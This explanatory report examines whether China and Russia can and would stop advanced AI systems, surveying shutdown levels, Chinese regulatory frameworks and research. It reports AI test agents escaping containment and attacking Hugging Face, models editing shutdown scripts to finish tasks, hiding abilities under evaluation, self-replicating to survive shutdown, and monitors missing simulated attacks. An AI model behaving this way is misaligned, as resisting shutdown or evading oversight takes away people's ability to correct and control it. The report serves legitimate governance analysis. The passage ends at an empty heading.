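# AI shutdown mechanisms in China and Russia, and whether their leaders would use them

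## What a shutdown mechanism is and what would count as serious work on one

A shutdown mechanism is any technical or legal means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether in training or in use. Examples include a power switch in a data centre and a law that lets a minister order a company to take a service offline. The subject has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 some 1,200 agents under test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, found ways to reach one another and the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it ended it, and only four days later did OpenAI establish that the agents were its own, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

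It is unclear whether anyone in China or Russia is doing serious work on ways to stop an advanced AI system, and whether their leaders would order a stop if they could.

Shutdown mechanisms exist mainly to prevent or end loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Chinese usage of the term is looser. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Under this definition, control is lost if the system does not run according to the aims people set for it, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The glossary also counts extremists' use of AI to learn about nuclear or biological weapons as loss of control, though a filter on the model's answers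 deals with that danger better than an off-switch does. So a Chinese official text about preventing loss of control may have little to do with shutdown, and one has to look at the measures it contains to find out.

### Five levels at which people can stop AI

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching a computer off is often a good safeguard, but points out that this assumes someone spots the danger in time, the danger sits in components people can reach, and stopping it does not create a worse hazard. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI agents. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model itself through its tools and servers to the power supply, and halting it at any one of them leaves something running or some effect in place. A coarser scheme with five levels is more useful for comparing governments: the model,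 the service, the compute, the country and the weapon.

At the level of the model, developers do the work before any emergency, by training the system to halt on command. Researchers call this property corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or turn it off without resisting. It is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives the example of a machine with the objective of fetching coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once switched off. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The dilemmas were artificial, and in a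 separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios the rate was about 16%. Even so, developers clearly cannot rely on an instruction alone to shut a model down. However, a model only produces output. Ordinary software has to act on that output, and people can stop that software by revoking a password or cutting a connection.

At the service level, the provider can withdraw a model from its users or roll it back to an earlier version. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another leading American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring them until 1 July. Withdrawing a model from users does not stop instructions that agents have already sent out, or a model in use inside the company, as OpenAI's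 agents were in July. It also cannot stop a model with open weights, which are parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify, because the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so shutdown at the service level is less effective in China than in the United States.

Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Whoever operates a data centre or supplies its electricity can cut the power or lock users out of a cluster, which stops everything on those machines regardless of how the model behaves. This does not stop copies on other machines or reverse payments already made, and a sudden power cut may destroy logs that investigators need. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades such tools by technical readiness.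 It rates controls at the data centre, including kill switches for chips, as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. It rates control mechanisms built into the chips as low, the grade for ideas without a working prototype.

A government can try to stop AI across a whole country by ordering every large training run or every large service to halt. A temporary halt that applies above some level of capability is called a pause. To enforce the order, the government must know where the chips are and reach everyone who operates them. The order can fail if data centres are hidden, if people run open-weight models on private computers, or if better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. Rivals abroad can also defeat its purpose by carrying on, so plans for an international halt rely on verification, which means ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement.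 Some of these tools are ready. Barnett and colleagues rated highly both inspections of data centres and the closing of chip factories, which outsiders can confirm by satellite. But most of the plans they examined also depend on tools with low readiness.

In a weapon system, a human operator can abort an attack, for instance by recalling a drone. This stops only that weapon, and the model inside it keeps running everywhere else it is deployed. Jamming can break the radio link that carries the order, and the attack may be over before the operator understands what is happening. An army could be good at aborting attacks without knowing how to halt a training run, so evidence about weapons applies poorly to the other levels.

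### Having a switch and being willing to use it

Having a way to stop a system is different from deciding to use it. Perez illustrates this with an accident in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Similarly, pilots are under orders to break off an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

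A shutdown can also happen without a law or mechanism designed for halting AI models. The American government had neither in June 2026, but its attempt to restrict foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown within days of the models' public release.

In China and Russia, the capability to shut down AI and the willingness to do so need separate evidence. A government that can close a company by decree plainly has authority, but it may have no way to find every copy of a model, or to switch off a cluster without also taking down hospital systems. A government with an excellent technical standard may never use it while a rival is ahead. Specifications, budgets and drills are relevant to capability, while incentives, past decisions to halt a technology and leaders' commitments are relevant to willingness. Barnett and colleagues warn that without preparation now, a halt will be difficult later "even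 if there is will to do so".

Who controls a shutdown mechanism also matters. The events of June showed users outside the United States the risk of foreign cut-off, the power of another state or its companies to disable technology that a country depends on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which would build that power into hardware, according to Axios in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Whoever issued the authorisations would have a strong shutdown mechanism at the level of compute, and countries that imported the chips would depend on the issuer. Their leaders could reasonably refuse this mechanism while wanting one of their own, so a refusal would not be evidence that they object to stopping AI.

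Attackers can target even a domestic off-switch. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. A state that fears sabotage therefore has some reason to be wary of any central off-switch, including its own.

### Four tests of seriousness

Work on a shutdown mechanism is serious if someone has specified the mechanism, funded it, tested it and assigned it to a person or office with authority to use it. A written statement that AI must remain under human control is easy to produce and meets none of these criteria. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a project can do well on one and badly on the rest.

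A shutdown specification has to state what stops, on what evidence and in what order, what investigators must preserve, and when the system may run again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, covers some of this. It would require developers to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut systems down. The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state, but it does not define a safe state. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

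Funding is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. A budget line, a staffed team or reserved computing time would count, but the field's many statements that research should happen do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, lists rapid response to AI incidents among the subjects that need research, which is better evidence of a gap than of work to fill it.

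*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests testing shutdown with a fire drill that turns off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Smaller tests can also be informative. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks by an AI system, Axios reports. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks, and it caught only eight of them every time. This tested only detection, not the stop that should follow. Still, a published failure is stronger evidence of serious work than an assurance that everything is controllable, and the same should hold for a Chinese or Russian laboratory.

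Oil refining offers a good model for assigning the authority to order a shutdown. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. South Korea's law on intelligent information services is much vaguer. It lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown, and Perez doubts that such dispersed power would work in a real emergency. In his study of 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI, about 80% involved no stop at all. Cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for a stop, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical capacity.

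American developers lead the field but would not pass all four tests either, so the fair comparison for China and Russia is with an unfinished mechanism. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying development or withholding a release, and Perez found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. In September 2026 OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were still developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For now, an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI says this arrangement would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

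### Where China and Russia stand in late 2026

China's best open-weight models trail the American leaders by some months, though estimates vary with what is measured. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that leading Chinese models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put the lag of the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at six to seven months in October 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of only 3% that month, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, but that figure rests on a single benchmark. On a broader index in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese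 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The article estimates that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs.

A lag of some months gives little protection, because Chinese developers already have systems for which a shutdown mechanism would be useful. In August 2026 Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, got around the closed environment in which the AI Security Institute was testing it, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

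The main Chinese regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. Official guidance under the CAC now includes circuit breakers, mechanisms that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and telecommunications, so it has an interest in AI's growth as well as its safety. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, handles much of the technical detail. In January 2025 it released a draft plan of current and future AI safety standards, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats as a base for emergency planning. Notable Chinese developers include Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The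 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Russia is further behind. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, which were half a year behind American ones, and blamed a shortage of computing power (Kommersant, *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*). Gref runs one of the companies being compared, so the gap with the United States is probably more than a year. Russian models did take the first six places on a test of 14,000 questions about Russia in early 2026, but researchers at ITMO University caution, in a study reported by Inc. Russia, that the test mostly measures local knowledge and does not measure programming or mathematical ability.

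Many Russian businesses have turned to Chinese models, which are cheaper and can run on servers inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). A developer cannot withdraw a copy of an open-weight model from a company's own machines, so to shut one down, the Russian authorities would have to go to the company or its data centre.

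Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, and Yandex, which began as a search engine, dominate Russian AI development. The Ministry of Digital Development handles technology policy, but the presidency has taken a larger role. In February 2026 Vladimir Putin appointed the members of a new presidential commission on AI. A deputy prime minister and a deputy chief of the presidential staff co-chair it, and its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, the digital minister, Sberbank's head Herman Gref and a former Yandex executive, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The commission is charged with analysing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures to "neutralize" them.

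## Chinese rules and official guidance on stopping AI systems

China has no general law on AI. Its regulators prefer to write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time, based on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. Official statements about stopping AI systems are therefore spread across documents with very different legal force. Laws and ministerial measures bind companies and carry penalties. Mandatory national standards are also binding, because it is illegal to sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet them. Policy "opinions" set out what the government wants from officials and companies, usually without penalties. Technical frameworks are only advisory, but they contain some of the most direct language about shutdown.

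### The safety framework and its revisions

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since. The framework is not legally binding. When the CAC announced the second version, it described the framework as a technical document of the committee, according to a translation in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

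The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), describes a loss-of-control scenario in one sentence at the end of a list of ethical risks. In it, a future AI acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. A table at the back pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. For this risk, a single clause recommends "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI in government, in critical infrastructure and in fields that directly affect public safety or health. The clause does not describe the measures, and it would not apply to a company training a dangerous model that nobody has yet used in those sectors.

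The first version also recommends more practical measures. Developers should be able to return a commercial model to an earlier version, and providers should keep a contractual right to end a service early if they detect misuse. Users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A hospital, for example, can more easily turn off its AI system if it can work without it. TC260 also wanted the government to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, though it did not specify the level. Registration would give officials a list of systems they might need to stop.

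The same document recommends that computing platforms have "uninterrupted infrastructure operation" and that providers maintain a minimum level of function during faults and attacks. These aims are sensible in an ordinary outage, but they conflict with a shutdown in an emergency caused by the AI itself. TC260 offered no rule for choosing between continued operation and shutdown.

Framework 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, has a more specific scenario in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to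 human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

This version also added a call for a shutdown mechanism, recommending "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations", as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The article also describes a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, which lists loss of control first. Under this principle, developers should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

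A circuit breaker acts without waiting for a person, while a one-click control leaves the judgement to a person and only makes the action quick. A circuit breaker is easy to set up on a stock exchange, because the exchange can measure the fall in an index. For an AI system, someone has to decide what to measure, such as attempts to reach the open internet or new copies of the model, and what level should trigger the breaker. A one-click control needs someone who is watching, understands what is happening and has permission to click. The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote specifies none of this, and "extreme situations" is too vague for an engineer to build into a trigger.

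Chinese specialists nevertheless saw the passage as a real change. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official-style explainer of Framework 2.0, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of its most important updates. In his view, it brought existential risks, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations. Officials could consider these risks and still do very little about them.

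### What changed in September 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats resistance to shutdown as a risk that models already pose. A boxed passage describes models that rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task after a user ordered them to close a service, and others that noticed they were being evaluated and hid their abilities or actions. It also describes models that broke out of isolation to improve a test score and intruded into real systems, which looks like a reference to OpenAI's agents in July. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports, so they are not evidence that Chinese bodies have run such tests.

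The passage concludes that this behaviour poses new challenges for the controllability and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of AI. Concern about interruptibility implies an understanding that an AI system can itself cause an order to stop to fail. This is a more advanced view than the first version's call for emergency measures in key sectors. It also casts some doubt on one-click control, since starting a shutdown script with a click is of little use if the model can edit the script.

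TC260 is also franker about where the technology is heading. In the preface, it says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. It acknowledges in the section on model risks that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open-source model. The principle on loss of control now singles out AI agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had asked for almost the same measures in July, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The committee may have been carrying out an instruction or repeating his phrases, as Chinese official documents routinely do.

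The new version has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, organisations should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When retiring an agent, organisations should revoke its credentials and clear leftover processes. The commentary compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

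These measures bear directly on shutdown because an organisation can revoke all of an agent's credentials only if it knows which ones belong to that agent, and it cannot do so if its agents share passwords. But the retirement procedure is written for an agent that cooperates and an administrator who has time, so it covers only part of what an emergency would require.

Official comments on the release of Framework 3.0 suggest that practice lags behind the text. The framework is meant to enable companies to detect, locate and deal with problems, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on China National Radio's website. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was a gap that urgently needed filling. His centre helped to write the framework, according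 to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortcomings. The foreign ministry's spokesman described the framework as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

### The Opinions on AI agents

The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. These bodies have much more power than a standards committee. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right, rather than as an application of language models.

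The Straits Times reports that, under the Opinions, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Opinions list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

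The four abilities make a reasonable outline of a shutdown procedure. The inclusion of recovery is welcome because most governments' rules are weak on what happens after a stop. Blocking is more ambiguous, because a developer could satisfy it by refusing a single payment or file deletion while the agent keeps working. That would be the right response to most everyday failures, but it is much less than halting every instance of an agent across thousands of customers.

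Giving the user the final say helps when an agent works for one person who is paying attention. It helps much less when a company runs hundreds of agents on its own servers, as OpenAI did in July. In that case the "user" is the developer, and nobody reads most of the agents' messages to one another. It also does not settle what happens when the user wants the agent to continue and everyone else needs it to stop.

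The Opinions have limited legal force. The Reuters report describes them as guidelines, although it also uses the word "require" for what they ask of developers. In Chinese administrative practice, ministries use implementation opinions to set policy direction, while penalties come from laws and formal measures. A ministry can still put pressure on a company that disregards them, and most large Chinese companies would comply. But the authorities evidently want something firmer, because they have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a version of the same report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the finished standard sets a testable requirement for interrupting an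 agent, offering an agent in China that fails the test will become unlawful, which would do more for shutdown than any other official measure in preparation.

### Binding powers to suspend a service

Regulators can already order some AI services to stop, mainly under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn or restrict that user, or suspend or end their access. Article 21 covers providers that break the rules themselves. Where no other law sets the penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the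 service.

Regulators can legally halt a service, but only if the rules have been broken, so an official who thinks a model is becoming dangerous would first have to identify a violation. The usual sequence of warning, correction and suspension suits a negligent company better than an emergency, though regulators could go straight to suspension by treating the case as serious. The measures set no deadline for taking a service offline.

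The larger gap is that the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model in training or one used only inside the company that built it. Scholars and company experts close to the drafting of Chinese AI law regard this as deliberate. Their article in *Science*, summarised in the Concordia AI newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a system that regulates service providers but exempts research and the open release of models to leave room for innovation. They also suggested a more cautious approach to frontier models. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped from an internal test as OpenAI's did, the measures would not apply when the escape began. Laws against hacking would apply only after the agents had broken into someone else's computers.

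China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an Article 20 on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research, data and computing resources, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and security oversight. It adds little if any new authority, although some readers thought it did. It sits in the chapter on support and promotion and puts no new binding duty on developers, as AI Safety in China points out. An older provision, Article 58 in the original numbering, is more relevant to emergencies. It allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), to deal with a major threat to public security. The government could use it to isolate a city's data centres from the rest of the network. The machines inside would keep running, but any hospital or bank system that depended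 on the same connection would eventually fail.

### Emergency planning

Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Officials have been extending this system to AI, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes. The national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, mentions AI, but plans at that level leave the procedures to lower-level bodies.

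TC260 wrote one such procedure, a practice guide to AI emergency response for companies that provide AI services, and released it on 22 September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the guide covers incidents involving harmful content, data and cyberattacks, and sorts them into four tiers by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security belongs in the top tier, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second. Under the guide, companies should set up response teams and escalation procedures, hold training and drills, and monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time with automated alerts. When an incident occurs, they should classify it, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if it is significant. Afterwards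 they should audit what happened.

Of all the Chinese texts, this guide comes closest to a working procedure for stopping an AI system. It lists people for a company to call, signals to watch and steps to take. But it doesn't mention loss of control, and the only frontier risk it mentions, briefly, is AI-driven cyberattacks. TC260 had called for circuit breakers in extreme situations just one week earlier. An emergency guide would naturally explain how a circuit breaker works, so the omission suggests that in autumn 2025 it was still only an idea. This evidence is slightly weaker because the committee had probably drafted the guide well before the framework was final. The procedures could also be useful in other kinds of incident, since a team that can take a chatbot offline within minutes because of a data leak can do the same in a more serious emergency.

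On paper, a halt in China could start in three ways. A provider can suspend its own service at any time, and under the guide it should do so in a serious incident. The CAC or another competent ministry can order a suspension after a violation. The State Council can approve restrictions on a region's networks. It remains unclear who would order a halt in the "extreme situations" of Framework 2.0. It might be a founder, a provincial cyberspace office or the Politburo, and the time they would need to act would differ by hours or days.

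The trigger is just as uncertain, because Tsinghua CISS found no settled definition of loss of control, and without one a company does not know which events should set off an alarm. Framework 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards office in China. These levels grade systems in advance, while the emergency guide's four tiers grade incidents. A rule could combine the two, for example by requiring immediate suspension after a top-tier incident in a system of the highest risk level. Framework 1.0 calls for timely, rapid and effective responses but gives no figure to compare with OpenAI's 30 minutes.

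### How likely the guidance is to become law

The effect of TC260's advice depends largely on whether it becomes binding on companies. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. They think the framework was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China took a different, vaguer initiative to the United Nations the following week. The committee issued a draft plan of safety standards within four months of the framework's first version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories contributed to the second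 version, so the companies that would have to comply already know its contents.

There is also some evidence that the framework is meant for a foreign audience. The first two versions came with official English translations, and the first version's stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. An expert quoted in China Daily praised Framework 2.0 for aligning China with international norms and offering a "China solution". But a document can serve both audiences, and the follow-up standards are hard to explain if the framework is mostly diplomacy, so Sheehan and Singer seem right on this point.

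The same record is less clearly relevant to shutdown. The standards that moved fastest deal with labelling, which helps the authorities trace content. As Sheehan and Singer themselves stress, the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. According to a later issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in late 2025 but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Events since then may have changed views. The Standard reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

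The focus on content could help with shutdown in one way. A regulator that suspends services over forbidden content has contacts at every provider and staff who are used to giving the order, and they could do the same with a dangerous model. But this enforcement covers only public services, so even after years of it the CAC would have learned little about halting a training run.

Chinese policy also gives priority to AI development. In the opening principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 names promoting AI innovation as the first task, and describes preventing risk as the starting point and ultimate aim of governance. These aims are harder to reconcile when a ministry must decide whether to switch off a leading company's model. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Geopolitechs likewise writes that the CAC has become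 cautious about new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through yearly updates of the framework.

Even formal standards may have limited effect. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce, given cutthroat competition and the pace at which Chinese companies release models. A shutdown requirement would be costlier than most of these measures, since a false alarm would take a revenue-earning service offline. However, Legal 500 reports that enforcement authorities have shifted their focus from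 writing rules to active supervision, which should make compliance easier to observe over the next year or two.

### The documents against the four tests

Chinese guidance has become more specific, moving from a single clause about emergency measures to named devices, a list of abilities for agent developers and a procedure for handling incidents. The emergency guide covers ordinary incidents at a public service reasonably well. For loss of control, the guidance names a mechanism but does not specify a limit, an operator or a rule for restarting. These details are most likely to appear in the mandatory standard on agents.

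The documents contain almost no information on funding. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and risk monitoring, but it specifies no amounts, and neither commitment mentions shutdown. The relevant spending would be in laboratories and research institutes.

TC260 called for emergency drills in 2024 and again in 2025, but these calls don't show that anyone held one. Wang Zhiwei's remark about missing guardrail tests suggests that more basic checks are not yet routine. A published account of an exercise in which a company cut off a leading model, including how long it took and what went wrong, would be more useful than another revision of the framework.

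For public AI services, authority is the strongest of the four. Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend a service without a new law or a court's permission. Their written authority is weakest during training and during use inside the company that built the system, which is where an advanced system might first become dangerous. A Chinese company would probably obey a telephone call from the CAC even if no article covered the case. But somebody would first have to know there was a reason to call, and Article 14's duty to report covers illegal content and lawbreaking users, not a model that has stopped following its developers' instructions.

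## Chinese research and company practice

Engineers in laboratories and companies have to build the circuit breakers that regulators call for in their frameworks. Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly since 2023, and much of it studies behaviour that would make a shutdown necessary or difficult. Companies have published much less, and many of them release their model weights, which limits their ability to stop those models later.

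### How much research there is

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The database grew by a couple of papers a month in 2023 and by 50 to 60 a month in mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode by Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in the country that July. In Concordia's 2025 survey, the monthly average rose from 11 to 26 within a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, which would put Chinese output anywhere from equal to several times smaller.

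These totals depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected preprints and papers relevant to frontier AI safety, covering alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), resistance to jailbreaks, ways to trace AI-generated content, and tests for dangerous abilities. *AI safety*, a research tracker from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has a broader definition. It lists 588 articles from Tsinghua University alone for 2019 to 2024, or about eight a month, close behind Carnegie Mellon's 646. China was already near the front several years ago by the Observatory's count but had barely started in 2023 by Concordia's.

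Neither total shows how many papers are about stopping an AI system, but the topics suggest a small minority. In 2024 Concordia saw Chinese evaluations starting to move beyond toxic or forbidden content to frontier risks such as power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons. A year later it found active work on aligning systems more capable than people, detecting deception, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). All of this is relevant to loss of control, but a better deception detector mainly helps people decide when to use a shutdown mechanism, which still has to be built separately.

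Corrigibility has some support in China as a general approach. Labenz found that the country's safety researchers mostly want AI systems to follow clear rules and comply reliably, and have little interest in giving a system good character and trusting its judgement. That preference favours systems that accept shutdown, but it doesn't provide a way to train them to do so. The experiments Perez cites show how often models disobey a plain instruction to allow a shutdown.

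### Four lines of work

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an AI system could make a working copy of itself without human help. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), they gave software tools for operating a computer to two mid-sized open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and ran ten trials with each. Meta's model succeeded in five trials and Alibaba's in nine. The team also found that a system could use this ability to survive a shutdown. The experiment assumes that a model can access its own weights, which is easy for a downloaded model and should be hard for a hosted one. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on switching off a single machine. The Cognitive Revolution compares the paper to self-replication research at Palisade Research, an American group.

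The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most developed scheme for deciding when to stop developing or deploying a model. It and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model that crosses neither can go into routine use. One that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The framework goes further than TC260's official guidance because it covers models still in training.

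In 2025 the laboratory applied the scheme to about 20 Chinese and Western models, including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Claude and GPT. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the models posed a non-trivial risk of helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and showed early signs of self-replication, deception and the ability to do AI research. Models trained to reason at length were generally more capable but less safe. None crossed a red line, so the scheme did not call for any suspension. The laboratory has no power over the companies whose models it tested.

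The work closest to an actual off-switch was presented at an event linked to the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. Many large models consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The researchers described a way to confine hazardous abilities to particular experts, which an operator could then switch off or remove while the model ran, leaving its other abilities working. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a developer could delete the hazardous experts before release, although a determined user might train the ability back in. The podcast's producers searched in English and Chinese and found no paper, so outsiders cannot check whether the method works.

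Chinese researchers have also studied whether models behave better when they notice they are being tested, notably in *Evaluation Faking* (2025). Such behaviour would be a problem for any shutdown drill, because a model that recognises the drill may obey and then behave differently in an emergency.

### What companies have promised

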